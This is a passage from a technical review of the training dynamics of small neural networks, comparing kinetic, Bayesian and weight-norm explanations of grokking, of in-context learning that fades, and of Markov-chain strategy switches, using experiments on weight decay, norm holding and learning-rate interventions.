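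Kim's modular-addition experiment comes closest to the conditions under which the simple timing predictions should hold. The delay rose almost in proportion to $(1-\beta_1)/(\eta\lambda)$, with a slope of 1.01 on logarithmic scales. The AdamW sweeps are not straightforward to repeat with plain gradient descent, because Truong and colleagues found that at $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$, weight decay shrank the weights almost to zero before the network could memorise anything.

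The evidence favours weight decay as the main influence on grokking time in these networks. A purely kinetic explanation does not predict the large effect of $\lambda$. A Bayesian explanation based on the number of distinct examples seen does not predict a switch after the first pass through the data, because that number has stopped growing. We cannot tell from the sweeps whether decay acts by favouring the solution with the smaller norm or by leaving some error for the slower strategy to learn from.

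### Data reuse and batch size

Replacing reused data with fresh data removes grokking instead of changing its timing. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add five-digit numbers. When they drew new pairs at every step, the training and test losses fell together. The network almost never saw the same pair twice, so memorising pairs would not have lowered its loss on later ones, and there was no memorising solution to switch from. When they restricted training to 700 examples, the network grokked. They found the same contrast on two other tasks with 512 examples each. These experiments show that reuse matters for grokking, but they cannot test what sets the time of the switch.

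The number of distinct examples does affect the time of the switch. In modular addition, Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked when trained on 30% to 50% of the pairs, more slowly at the lower end, and had not grokked after 40,000 epochs when trained on 10% or 20%. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, the fraction of data used for training had a steeper exponent than $\eta$ or $\lambda$. A Bayesian would expect more data to help, but so would a supporter of norm pressure, because memorising a larger dataset requires larger weights.

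Truong and colleagues tried to explain the effect of task size through the norm ratio. They trained on half of all pairs for moduli from 53 to 127, which raised the number of training examples from about 1,400 to 8,100. The delay after memorising fell from 2,086 steps to 585, a factor of 3.6. The logarithm of the norm ratio fell by a factor of only 1.7, so if the contraction rate is constant, the norm ratio accounts for less than half of the change in delay on a logarithmic scale. Changing the modulus changes the task as well as the amount of data, so the additional evidence may not explain the rest.

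The grokking sweeps provide little evidence about batch size. Truong and colleagues used batches of 512 in their earlier runs, while Truong, Doan and colleagues used the whole dataset at every step, as did Kim. Comparing switch times across these papers would not isolate the effect of batch size, because the architectures and optimisers differ too.

### The missing test on transient solutions

The clocks would be more informative for switches from generalising to memorising, since experimenters can supply fresh sequences at every step while keeping the set of tasks fixed. Existing results on these switches mostly concern $\lambda$, and they conflict on the direction of its effect. A stronger penalty made ICL fade earlier in Nguyen and Reddy's experiments but preserved it in those of Singh and colleagues. Both Singh and colleagues and Carroll and colleagues saw switches at $\lambda = 0$, which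 cannot have followed the norm-pressure clock because it does not advance without weight decay.

That leaves the kinetic and Bayesian explanations, which varying $\eta$ and $B$ could separate. Wurgaft and colleagues' annealing experiments changed the learning-rate schedule rather than halving $\eta$ throughout training. The main results of these studies include no sweep over batch size and no comparison of fresh with repeated sequences. Experiments on a transient solution that vary $\eta$ with $B$, $\lambda$ with $B$, or all three on the same task appear to be missing, although an appendix or a less prominent paper may contain one of them.

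Carroll and colleagues' regression task would suit such a test. With 64 tasks and batches of 1,024 sequences, the loss on new tasks began to rise at step 9,200. If the Bayesian explanation is right, doubling the batch size should bring the rise forward to about step 4,600, and halving the learning rate $\eta$ throughout should make no difference. If the kinetic explanation is right, doubling the batch size should make no difference under plain gradient descent, but could bring the rise forward to about step 6,500 under Adam. Halving $\eta$ would then delay the rise to step 18,400 if $\eta$ were constant, but it was still increasing in those runs. If it increased linearly from zero, the delay would be only to about step 13,000.

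## Experiments that change weight decay or hold the norm fixed

A sweep over the weight decay coefficient $\lambda$ changes several things at once, because stronger decay lowers the weight norm and also leaves more training error. Researchers have run more direct experiments by removing decay altogether, to see whether a switch needs it, or by holding the norm at a chosen value while training continues.

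### In-context learning fades without decay

Singh and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of eight labelled images and a query. Three of the eight images came from the query's class, and every class kept the same label throughout training, so both in-context learning (ICL) and in-weights learning (IWL) gave the right answer. They trained for up to 50 million steps with no penalty on the weights, whereas earlier experiments with these settings had stopped at 500,000 steps, before ICL accuracy peaked. ICL accuracy rose and then fell, while the training loss kept decreasing. Almost every sequence was new, because batches of 32 give at most 1.6 billion sequences out of more than $10^{27}$ possible.

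A moderate L2 penalty preserved ICL and made IWL fade instead (see the section on norm pressure). With penalty coefficients above 0.0001, however, ICL faded again and IWL never developed, which the paper attributes to excessive regularisation. Weight decay on either the convolutional image encoder or the MLP layers reduced the fading of ICL, but decay on the attention layers alone did not.

Nguyen and Reddy's kinetic model predicts the reverse: removing the penalty should preserve ICL, because ICL persists in that model unless a penalty weakens the copying part. The difference may come from the tasks. Nguyen and Reddy's query exactly repeats an item in the sequence, so copying can in principle remove all of the loss. In Singh and colleagues' task, the matching images are usually different drawings of the same character, and an imperfect match leaves some loss for stored labels to remove.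 The later *Strategy Coopetition* experiments fit this reading, because ICL persisted once the matching image was identical to the query. Nguyen and Reddy's model may therefore be right about exact matches but leave out what makes ICL fade when matches are inexact.

Weight decay on the MLP layers makes labels harder to store, which would slow IWL under any of the three explanations, so its effect doesn't show that the norm causes the fade. Singh and colleagues think ICL and IWL compete for space in the network. ICL faded more slowly when they made the embeddings wider, but width did not consistently help networks trained on sequences that only ICL could solve. They conclude that the wider networks kept ICL longer because IWL interfered with it less.

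### Grokking while the norm rises

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent, squared error and no weight decay. The test loss fell much later than the training loss, and the weight norm rose during training.

They explain the delay by how little the network's features change at first. Near the starting weights $w_0$, the output is approximately

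$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0),$$

which is a linear model with fixed features. Training that stays in this range is called lazy. A lazy network can fit its training set, but it generalises badly if its initial features do not suit the task. The test loss falls later, when the features themselves change.

Kumar and colleagues controlled laziness by multiplying the network's output by a constant $\alpha$ and dividing the learning rate by $\alpha^2$. At the start of training, the output then changes as fast as it would without the scaling, but the weights move $\alpha$ times more slowly. With $\alpha = 100$, the network fits the data after its weights have moved a hundredth of the usual distance, so its features have hardly changed by then.

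Their main example is a regression task in which the answer is the square of one direction in a $D$-dimensional input. A fixed-feature model needs roughly $D^2$ examples to learn such a function, while a network that learns features needs roughly $D$. With a training set between these sizes, the network first fitted a poor, partly linear function and generalised only after its weights turned towards the relevant direction. Making $\alpha$ small enough removed the delay in this task and in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition with AdamW.

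This account also explains why large starting weights make grokking more likely. In a two-layer network, multiplying the starting weights by $\sigma$ has about the same effect as multiplying the output by $\sigma^2$. Earlier researchers who increased the starting norm attributed grokking to the norm, but they had also made the network lazier.

With cross-entropy loss, removing weight decay usually stops grokking. Prieto and colleagues traced this to the gradient, which points largely along the weight vector once the network answers every training example correctly. Following it enlarges the logits without changing any answers, until rounding errors reduce the gradient to zero. When they removed the component along the weight vector from every update, their networks generalised without weight decay and without the usual delay. They conclude that weight decay works mainly by preventing this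 growth in the logits.

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, also report generalisation without weight decay and with a rising norm, but their evidence is weaker. They trained a teacher network on arithmetic modulo 113, then trained a student to match the teacher's outputs on arithmetic modulo 107. The student generalised with only 20% of the pairs. Without the teacher, training on 30% of the pairs produced grokking with decay but not without it, at least within 15,000 iterations. The teacher supplies information about the rule and often removes the delay, so these runs provide little evidence about what drives an ordinary late switch.

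### What grokking without decay leaves open

Kumar's and Prieto's results refute the claim that grokking needs explicit weight decay or a falling norm. They do not rule out that gradient descent itself favors small norms. In Musat's two-weight model, training without decay from the starting weights $(0,0)$ ends at $(1,1)$. The norm rises, but no other weights that fit the training case have a smaller norm.

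A rising norm is also compatible with Varma and colleagues' efficiency argument. Suppose that, in a two-layer network, a memorising circuit needs a squared norm of 100 per unit of logit and a generalising circuit needs 50. A network that memorises with a squared norm of 1,000 produces a logit of 10. If it later generalises with a squared norm of 1,500, it produces a logit of 30. The norm has risen, but the generalising circuit is still more efficient because it would need a squared norm of only 500 to produce the original logit of 10.

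Prieto and colleagues cite a proof by Lyu and Li that, after certain networks have fitted their data, gradient descent increases their margin relative to the appropriate power of the norm. The margin is the lead of the correct logit over the largest wrong one. The solution with the largest relative margin also needs the smallest norm for a given margin, so without weight decay, norm pressure could survive as an implicit bias toward efficient solutions.

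This defence works less well for Kumar and colleagues' networks. Squared error fixes the size of the correct outputs, so a network with low training loss can't keep enlarging its outputs. If the norm rises between two solutions that both fit the data, the later solution uses larger weights to produce nearly the same outputs.

### Holding the norm fixed

The most direct experiment on the norm is *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, a preprint from June 2026. Truong, Doan and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 40% of the pairs in addition modulo 59, using AdamW with $\lambda = 1$. In ordinary runs, the norm was about 54.6 when test accuracy reached 90%. They then repeated the training, rescaling all the weight matrices by a common factor after each step to hold the norm at 0.85 to 1.30 times that value. Each run with a held norm had the same starting weights, data split and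 early training as the ordinary run with the same seed.

The table gives the median time to grok over 16 seeds at the lowest and highest of four learning rates.

| Held norm, relative to usual | Held norm | Steps, $\eta = 0.001$ | Steps, $\eta = 0.008$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

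Networks grokked at every norm in the table. A few seeds at the highest norm had not grokked after 30,000 steps, but all 12 did in a repeat that allowed 160,000. In a finer sweep, the time to grok grew exponentially with the held norm up to 1.25 times the usual value, roughly doubling with each additional 10% of the usual norm.

At the lowest learning rate, none of the networks held at 1.30 grokked before step 20,000. Anyone who stopped the experiment there would have concluded that a high norm prevents grokking. In the norm-contraction formula, $V_\star$ is a threshold that the squared norm must reach, but at 1.30 the squared norm stayed 69% above its usual value at grokking. $V_\star$ therefore seems to be the squared norm that a free run happens to have when it groks.

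Truong, Doan and colleagues rescaled the norm once, to between 0.70 and 1.30 times its usual value, and then let training continue. The median time to grokking stayed within about 15% of that in ordinary runs, because the optimiser soon restored the norm. If grokking only required the norm to cross a threshold, pushing it below the threshold once should have caused an early switch.

LayerNorm weakened the effect. In a one-layer attention model with LayerNorm, holding the norm of any one group of weights changed the time by at most a factor of about two. Without LayerNorm, the median rose from 718 steps with the norm held at 0.85 to 73,966 at 1.15, a much steeper increase than in the two-layer network. This is expected if the norm matters only when it changes the size of the outputs.

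### What the norm acts through

A larger norm lowers the effective learning rate, so each optimiser step turns the weight vector by a smaller angle. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) reports a language-model run in which weight decay applied only early in training left smaller weights, and so larger turns per step, long after the decay had ended.

Smaller turns explain little of the delay in the norm-holding experiment, though. If the update size stays the same, going from the lowest to the highest norm makes each turn about 1.5 times smaller, but the time to the switch increased 19-fold. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened that time by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2. The simple kinetic and norm-pressure timing models both predict a factor of eight, so neither describes these runs well.

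Most of the delay from a larger weight norm seems to come from larger logits. In *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, Truong (2026) held the norm fixed and divided the logits by a constant $\tau$ before calculating the loss. At the usual norm and $\tau = 1$, networks took 3,675 steps to grok. With the norm 15% higher, they took 12,600 steps at $\tau = 1$ but 3,450 at $\tau = 1.7$. The time to memorise hardly changed. Restoring the usual logit size removed 83% and 89% of the additional delay for the two moduli tested.

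Large logits leave little error to learn from. If the correct logit exceeds each wrong one by $z$, the probability of a wrong answer shrinks roughly as $e^{-z}$. If learning speed were proportional to this error, the delay would grow as $e^{z}$, which could produce the exponential pattern. But this argument is incomplete because AdamW partly cancels a uniform decrease in gradient size, and Truong treats the exponential only as an empirical pattern.

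Dividing the logits by $\tau$ is also nearly the same as setting Kumar and colleagues' output scale to $\alpha = 1/\tau$. They would say the network learns features sooner because it is less lazy, while Truong says the network's probabilities are less saturated. Both are kinetic accounts, and this experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

With squared error, a 15% larger norm multiplied the grokking time by 1.7 to 1.9, compared with 3.4 for cross-entropy. Under squared error, the targets fix the size of the outputs, so the remaining effect must have a cause other than output size.

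### A rate, with two readings

The norm causes part of the delay in these networks, but it sets the rate of the switch, not a threshold for it. This fits the kinetic explanation, because a smaller norm leaves more error to train the generalising circuit. It also fits a version of norm pressure, because holding the norm fixed still leaves pressure on individual weights.

Each step in the norm-holding experiment has the form

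$$w_{t+1} = c_t\big[(1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta\,u_t\big],$$

where $u_t$ is Adam's update and $c_t$ is the factor that restores the chosen norm. That factor undoes the uniform shrinking from weight decay, so $\lambda$ has almost no direct effect. But if Adam's updates alone would lengthen the weight vector by 0.1%, restoring the norm shrinks every weight by 0.1%. A weight that no longer helps the loss then halves in about 693 steps, just as it would with $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$. Rescaling thus replaces constant decay with decay whose strength depends on the updates.

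At a fixed total norm, the network can lower its loss by moving towards whichever solution produces larger logits for that norm. It should therefore end up using the more efficient circuit, whatever the fixed norm is. The switch should also be slower at a larger norm, because an update of a given size lengthens a longer weight vector by a smaller fraction and so produces weaker decay.

The experiment with $\tau$ favours the kinetic explanation of the timing. Dividing all logits by the same number changes neither the norm nor which circuit is more efficient, yet it changed the grokking time almost fourfold. Efficiency may still determine which solution the network ends up with.

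### How reliable the result is

The main study comes from a small private research group in Hanoi, with co-authors at a bank and a banking academy. The group has released its code. Truong is also the first author of the main study, so the experiment with $\tau$ is not an independent check.

To test whether the repeated rescaling itself disrupts training and causes the delay, Truong continued networks from the same saved state at step 800. Networks held at their step-800 norm grokked after another 7,200 steps. Those held 15% higher took 24,162 steps, and those held at the step-800 norm divided by 1.15 took 1,525. All three groups underwent the same rescaling, so the difference came from the norm.

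The claim that networks grok at every held norm is less certain. At 1.25 times the usual norm, networks grokked after about 25,400 steps at ordinary precision, but when Truong repeated the runs with more precise arithmetic, they had not grokked after 60,000. Rounding errors had apparently helped the less precise runs grok. At 1.15, the runs took similar times at both precisions. The delay might therefore grow faster than exponentially at high norms, or networks might never grok above some norm. There also seems to be a lower limit, because with modulus 31, networks held at 0.85 memorised but did not grok within the training budget.

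Truong, Doan and colleagues also claim that weight decay cannot produce the high-norm states in which grokking is slow, but their comparison used only $\lambda \ge 1$. The same paper reports a norm of about 63 at grokking for $\lambda = 0.3$, which matches the norm they held at 1.15, so weaker decay evidently can reach at least part of this range. On sparse parity, where the label depends on a few bits of a longer input, they found that holding a high norm gave the same delays as weaker decay.

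The closest thing to an independent replication is a single-author preprint, *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026). Howe trained one-layer transformers without LayerNorm on addition modulo 97. Holding the norm low made grokking a median of 8.6 times faster, and lower norms gave larger speed-ups. This supports the effect at low norms.

Howe's high-norm runs are harder to interpret. He trained 30 networks with an additional loss that grouped examples by their correct answer, which raised the norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150, and 22 of them generalised. When he imposed the same norms on ordinary training, none of 15 networks generalised within 50,000 epochs. But if the delay kept growing exponentially with the norm at the rate measured in the attention model without LayerNorm, doubling the norm would make the delay about five million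 times longer. We therefore can't tell from these failures whether the high norm prevented generalisation or only delayed it. The networks with the additional loss had much less saturated probabilities, which fits Truong's view that logit size matters more than the norm itself.

### Holding the norm during a fade

No published experiment appears to hold the norm fixed while a transient solution fades. Singh and colleagues' task would suit such a test, since ICL fades there without weight decay. If storing labels requires a larger norm, holding the norm at its value when ICL peaks should slow or stop the fade. If the remaining error sets how fast ICL fades, holding the norm below that value should leave more error and make ICL fade sooner. Changing $\tau$ at a fixed norm would vary the error without changing how much weight the network has available.

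However, holding the total norm fixed could itself cause a fade. As the MLP layers stored more labels and their weights grew, the rescaling would shrink the attention weights along with everything else, imitating the penalty on attention that Nguyen and Reddy's model needs. The experimenter could avoid this by holding the attention and MLP norms fixed separately. They would also have to remove any LayerNorm, or hold fixed the norm of the output weights that follow it, because the total norm is a poor guide to the size of the logits in a normalised network.

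## Experiments that change learning speed or the starting point

Changing weight decay or the norm can alter both where training ends and how fast it gets there. An experimenter can isolate speed by multiplying every update to some of the weights by a constant. This doesn't change the loss, the weights that minimise the penalised loss, or the Bayesian posterior, which depends only on the prior and the data. If the network still ends up with a different solution, an explanation based only on the loss, the penalty or the posterior is wrong for that case.

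### Rescaling the decay as well

The constant has to multiply the weight decay too, or the optimum moves. Musat's two-weight model, which learns from the single case 1 + 1 = 2, shows why. With a weak L2 penalty it ends near $(1, 1)$. Suppose an experimenter multiplies the loss gradient for $w_2$ by $\rho = 0.1$ and leaves the decay alone. The loss gradient $g$ is the same for both weights, so training stops where

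$$g = -\lambda w_1, \qquad \rho\,g = -\lambda w_2.$$

This gives $w_2 = \rho\,w_1$. The model ends near $(1.82, 0.18)$ and outputs 6.4 for 3 + 5. This happens because the change makes the penalty on $w_2$ ten times stronger relative to its loss gradient, though the experimenter might attribute it to learning speed. If $\rho$ multiplies the decay as well, the model ends near $(1, 1)$ as before, but takes about 5.5 times as long to close the gap between the weights.

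Without decay ($\lambda = 0$), learning speed alone can change the final solution. If the model starts from $(0, 0)$, slowing $w_2$ tenfold again leads to $(1.82, 0.18)$. Every pair of weights that sums to 2 fits the training case, and the learning speeds determine which pair training reaches.

Adam and AdamW rescale each weight's updates, so multiplying all of a weight's gradients by 0.1 has almost no effect. To slow that weight's learning, the experimenter has to lower its learning rate instead, which in AdamW also slows its weight decay by the same factor.

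### Four strategies for Markov chains

Gibson and colleagues changed how fast two-layer transformers learned one circuit, using a task that Park and colleagues had introduced. Before training, they drew $M$ random Markov chains with ten states each. Each training sequence came from one of these chains and was up to 256 states long, and the network had to predict each next state.

The network can solve this task in four ways. It can use only how often each state occurs, or it can also use which state follows which. With either kind of information, it can estimate the probabilities from the sequence alone, which works on new chains, or it can identify which of the $M$ training chains produced the sequence and retrieve that chain's stored probabilities.

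Suppose a sequence of 200 states contains state A 40 times and state B 20 times, and B came directly after A 15 times. If the current state is A, the estimated probability that B comes next is $(20+1)/(200+10) = 0.10$ from counting states and $(15+1)/(40+10) = 0.32$ from counting transitions. The added 1 and 10 come from a uniform prior over the ten possible states.

Every network began by counting states. With few chains, it then moved to retrieval, recognising chains first by their state frequencies and later by their transitions. With more than about 94 chains, it switched abruptly from counting states to counting transitions. Between about 94 and an estimated 7,000 chains, it later moved to retrieval. Above 7,000, Gibson and colleagues expect it to keep counting transitions indefinitely.

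They also traced the circuits. To count transitions, the first attention layer attends to the previous state, and the second attends to the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. To retrieve a chain by its transitions, the second attention layer averages information about neighbouring states into one vector that identifies the chain, and the second MLP uses this vector to look up the probabilities. When the researchers replaced the vector with one from another chain's sequence, the network predicted the next state as if the sequence came from that other chain.

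For an ideal predictor, retrieval by transitions has the lowest training loss both above and below the lower threshold. The threshold therefore separates training runs in which the network counts transitions before it memorises from runs in which it does not.

Loss alone could still explain the lower threshold. Recognising a chain by its state frequencies gets harder as $M$ grows, and at some $M$ this strategy becomes less accurate than counting transitions. A network that always moved to the more accurate strategy would then show a threshold, whatever its learning speeds. Slowing one circuit tests this explanation because it doesn't change the accuracy of either strategy.

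### Slowing the generalising circuit

Gibson and colleagues slowed the transition-counting circuit by reducing the gradient through the first layer's attention to the previous state to a tenth of its normal size. This did not change the network's predictions at any given weights, but it roughly doubled the threshold.

A network qualified as having learned to count transitions if its second layer's attention to the relevant earlier positions ever exceeded 0.45. Ordinary runs had 10,000 steps to reach this level, and slowed runs had 100,000. The extra time made success more likely, so stopping the slowed runs too soon doesn't explain their higher threshold.

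The intervention did not change the network's capacity, the loss of each strategy or the posterior, so the result counts against any explanation of the lower threshold that depends only on these. It supports a race between circuits, in which an early lead can decide the outcome even if the other circuit would eventually predict better.

They don't mention changing the weight decay, but this hardly matters at their settings of $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, because decay alone would shrink a weight by about 1% in 10,000 steps and about 10% in 100,000.

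A bigger concern is that the intervention may shift the points where training can stop, as well as changing its speed, because it reduces only part of each weight's gradient. For example, a weight at an ordinary minimum might receive a gradient of 1 through the previous-state attention and −1 through everything else, so that it stays put. The intervention reduces the first part to 0.1, so the total becomes $0.1 - 1 = -0.9$ and the weight moves away, even though the loss is the same. This probably matters little for the lower threshold, because the race takes place early, when the network is still far from a minimum. A lower learning rate for the weights that determine the first layer's attention would avoid the problem.

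It is also hard to judge whether a doubling of the threshold is the right size of effect. If memorisation takes time proportional to $M^\nu$, making the other circuit ten times slower should multiply the threshold by $10^{1/\nu}$. With the exponent of 0.7 that Nguyen and Reddy measured for lists of labels, the threshold would rise 27-fold. A doubling would need $\nu$ to be about 3.3. The exponent may differ for Markov chains, or the circuit may have slowed by much less than a factor of ten, since AdamW partly compensates for smaller gradients. Gibson and colleagues checked with plain SGD that the intervention delayed transition counting and left early memorisation unaffected, but we can't infer the size of the delay under AdamW from this check.

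### Telling the network which chain it is in

In a second experiment, Gibson and colleagues sped up memorisation by letting the network learn a vector for each chain and adding the correct chain's vector to the input of the second MLP. The threshold rose about tenfold. In a check with plain SGD, the extra information sped up memorisation when there were few chains, but didn't affect how quickly networks learned to count transitions when there were many chains.

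This larger effect is weaker evidence for the kinetic explanation, because the intervention also changes what the network has to learn. An ordinary network must identify the chain from the sequence before looking up its probabilities, but a network that is given the chain's identity only has to look them up. Supplying the identity also makes memorising more accurate, especially near the start of a sequence, where there are too few states to identify the chain.

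A Bayesian would expect the threshold to rise, because memorising now has a larger advantage in loss and needs a shorter program. A supporter of norm pressure could expect the same, because a network that doesn't have to recognise chains may need smaller weights. A cleaner experiment would keep the task the same and raise the learning rate of the weights that store the chains.

### How long the generalising circuit takes to form

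The kinetic explanation would be stronger if researchers could calculate in advance how long a network takes to learn each of the two competing solutions. Gibson and colleagues derived one of these times, the time needed to learn to count transitions, for a simplified transformer trained on an unlimited number of Markov chains. This transformer has eight learned parameters besides its positional ones.

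Two weak correlations in the data start the process. One is that a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to its state from two steps earlier, which pushes the first layer to attend to the previous state. The other pushes the second layer to match the current state with its earlier occurrences. Both attention patterns grow slowly at first and then rapidly strengthen each other, so the loss drops suddenly after a long plateau.

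The researchers tested this by randomly replacing the second-to-last state in each sequence, which removes the first correlation. As the theory predicts, attention to the previous state then grew with the square of training time instead of linearly.

The theory also predicts that, when the network is trained only on the last state of each sequence, the formation time grows with the sequence length $\ell$ as $\ell/\log\ell$. Doubling the length from 512 to 1,024 should therefore multiply the formation time by 1.8. This prediction held in a larger transformer with plain SGD and a simple position encoding. It failed with rotary position encoding, and AdamW also changed how the formation time depended on length. The networks in the threshold experiments used both rotary encoding and AdamW, so the theory explains why the circuit forms abruptly but cannot predict when it forms in those networks.

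### Why counting transitions later gives way

The speed experiments show what determines whether a network learns to count transitions before it memorises, but not why it later stops counting. Gibson and colleagues attribute the fading of the counting solution to retrieval having a lower training loss, and regard it as a form of overfitting. Norm pressure could contribute only to very slow fades, because at their settings weight decay alone takes 693,000 steps to halve a weight.

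Another speed experiment could test the fade directly by halving the memorising circuit's learning speed once a network has learned to count transitions. If lower loss drives the fade through ordinary learning, the delay before the fade should roughly double. The delay also doubles in the simplified version of Nguyen and Reddy's theory, where an L2 penalty weakens the copying part. On the Bayesian explanation, the fade should come after the same number of examples as it would without the slowdown. The experiment would test the Bayesian account of the timing but would not separate the other two explanations.

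The fade takes longer with more chains. Gibson and colleagues measured the delay from the moment a network began to count transitions until its training loss fell below that of an ideal transition counter, which requires some memorisation. They fitted the delay with the form

$$\Delta t \propto (M_2 - M)^{-2}, \qquad M_2 \approx 7{,}000,$$

plus a linear offset. If this is right, the delay becomes infinite at $M_2$, and networks trained on more chains never memorise. Both the threshold and the exponent come from extrapolating the medians of four seeds.

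They also estimated the threshold from the share of chains that networks would eventually memorise. This share falls once there are more than about 256 chains, and a straight line fitted to the values reaches zero near 5,000 chains. The two estimates roughly agree, though both depend on the choice of curve.

In the Bayesian formula for the crossover time, the delay becomes infinite only if the loss advantage $\Delta L$ shrinks to zero or the complexity term becomes infinite. For ideal predictors, $\Delta L$ is positive at every finite $M$, so the delay would stay finite and follow something like the power law $M^{1.4}$ in the earlier example. The table compares this power law with the fitted divergence, ignoring the offset and setting the delay at 1,000 chains to 1.

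| Number of chains | Power law $M^{1.4}$ | Divergence at 7,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 4,000 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| 6,000 | 12 | 36 |
| 6,900 | 15 | 3,600 |

The power-law and divergence curves separate clearly only near the threshold, where the runs would have to be longest. If the fade took 100,000 steps with 1,000 chains, then with 6,000 chains it would take 1.2 million steps under the power law and 3.6 million under the divergence. With 6,900 chains, it would take 1.5 million and 360 million steps, respectively.

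A Bayesian could accept a finite threshold by replacing the ideal loss advantage with the advantage that the network can actually reach. If this falls to zero in a straight line at $M_2$, and the complexity term hardly changes nearby, the formula gives

$$N^* \propto (M_2-M)^{-1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the exponent is 2, as in the fit. The straight-line fall in the share of memorised chains makes this assumption plausible. But a kinetic model gives the same exponent if the difference in growth rates is proportional to the same advantage and learning slows in the same way, so we cannot use the exponent to tell the two explanations apart. Both explanations also require knowing the loss that a real network can reach, which nobody can calculate from the ideal predictors alone.

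Gibson and colleagues think limited representation is the likely cause of the upper threshold. To study it, they built a network with only the parts needed for retrieval. Its threshold rose roughly exponentially with the size of the vector that identifies the chain, as long as the vector had fewer entries than the chain's 100 transition probabilities. Removing one of the two hidden layers that turn this vector into predictions cut the threshold tenfold, while adding a layer to the part that builds the vector made almost no difference. This suggests that looking up the stored probabilities is harder than recognising the chain.

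However, these runs stopped at 400,000 steps, so a network that learns to look up the probabilities very slowly would give the same result as one that cannot represent them. The regression task has the same uncertainty. Carroll and colleagues could not tell why networks trained on many tasks never switched away from ridge regression.

### All-or-nothing outcomes

The random seed alone can change which strategy a network learns. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains, varying only the seed. Some learned early to count transitions, and the rest still had not after 50,000 steps. Nguyen and Reddy saw a similar split near their own threshold.

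In Wurgaft and colleagues' model, every network should lie halfway between the two strategies when the odds are even. That does not happen at this threshold, but their model compares only a final memorising predictor with a final generalising one, while the race here involves a cruder strategy, recognising chains by state frequencies.

A Bayesian could instead treat each trained network as one random sample from the posterior. If the posterior gives two strategies equal probability, about half of the networks would use each, so a split between seeds doesn't by itself refute the Bayesian explanation. It would be more informative to train several networks from each set of starting weights, shuffling the data differently each time. If the same starting weights nearly always lead to the same strategy, the outcome depends on the start, as the kinetic explanation predicts.

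### Training a grokked network on less data

Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on all 12,769 pairs in addition modulo 113 until they had learned the general rule, then continued training them on a small subset. When the subset was small enough, the networks showed what the paper calls ungrokking, in which accuracy on the other pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%.

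This forgetting is unusual because the researchers only removed examples. Networks often forget an old task when they learn a new one, but these networks already answered all the remaining pairs correctly, so nothing in the smaller dataset contradicted the rule.

The subset size at which accuracy collapsed did not depend on the strength of weight decay, $\lambda$. In modular addition, the curves of final accuracy against subset size almost coincided for different values of $\lambda$. Varma and colleagues trained for another 100,000 steps on each subset and found the same for most of the other arithmetic and permutation tasks they tried.

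Circuit efficiency predicts this result, which is among the best evidence for norm pressure. A prior based on program length also predicts it, because a table of stored sums grows with the dataset, and its length does not depend on $\lambda$. But this Bayesian explanation works only if the current training set alone counts as data. If the removed pairs still counted as evidence, the posterior would continue to favour the rule.

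A kinetic explanation without decay doesn't predict the collapse, since the remaining examples leave almost no error to learn from. Running the same experiment at $\lambda = 0$ would test whether decay is needed, which the overlap between curves for different positive values of $\lambda$ cannot show.

The critical dataset size depends on where training starts. One network that started from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while networks that had already grokked settled at about 70% with 800 to 1,000. If the critical size were simply the point where the two circuits have equal norms, it should be the same from both starting points. Varma and colleagues conclude that the concept of a critical size is oversimplified.

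They suggest that a network can learn several versions of the general rule, and that the more efficient ones take longer to learn. In the earlier example, the critical size would fall from 2,000 to 900 if training on the full dataset produced a version of the rule with a squared norm of 450 instead of 1,000.

One of their runs fits this idea. With 1,532 training pairs, test accuracy stayed at about 55% for ten million epochs. The norm then fell suddenly and accuracy rose to 100%, as if the network had found a more efficient version of the rule.

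Varma and colleagues also found that, on the same data, networks that started from the general solution always ended with a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights. The randomly started networks had therefore not found the best solution available. Norm pressure may explain which solution is better, but the starting point still affects whether training reaches it.

### Starting from the other solution

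A stricter test would start two networks from opposite solutions and train both on the same data. If only the loss, the penalty and the posterior matter, both networks should end with the same solution. If the kinetic explanation is right, they could keep different solutions for a very long time, because a network that already fits the data has little error left to learn from.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* reports half of such a test. A network that started with fully formed CIWL, the strategy that normally replaces ICL, did not acquire ICL when trained on the ordinary data, so the data alone do not force a network to pass through ICL. The Bayesian explanation can account for this if the earlier training counts as evidence for CIWL. If the count of examples instead restarts at zero, the simpler strategy should return first.

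However, the result does not prove that the two strategies compete. Turnbull and Simon's account predicts the same result, because a network that starts with the complete memorising solution has no missing components to learn and so should not go back through the generalising solution.

For the regression task, no published experiment appears to compare networks started from ridge and from dMMSE. With 512 tasks, a researcher could first train one network to imitate the outputs of ridge regression and another to imitate those of dMMSE. Both would then train on the ordinary data. The explanations make these predictions, with limited capacity as a further possibility:

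| Explanation | Start from ridge | Start from dMMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, counting only the new data | Stays at first, then moves to dMMSE | Returns to ridge, then moves to dMMSE |
| Kinetic, with $\lambda = 0$ | Moves towards dMMSE slowly, if at all | Stays at dMMSE |
| Norm pressure, with $\lambda > 0$ | Ends at the lower penalised loss | Ends at the lower penalised loss |
| Limited capacity | Stays near ridge | Never imitates dMMSE accurately |

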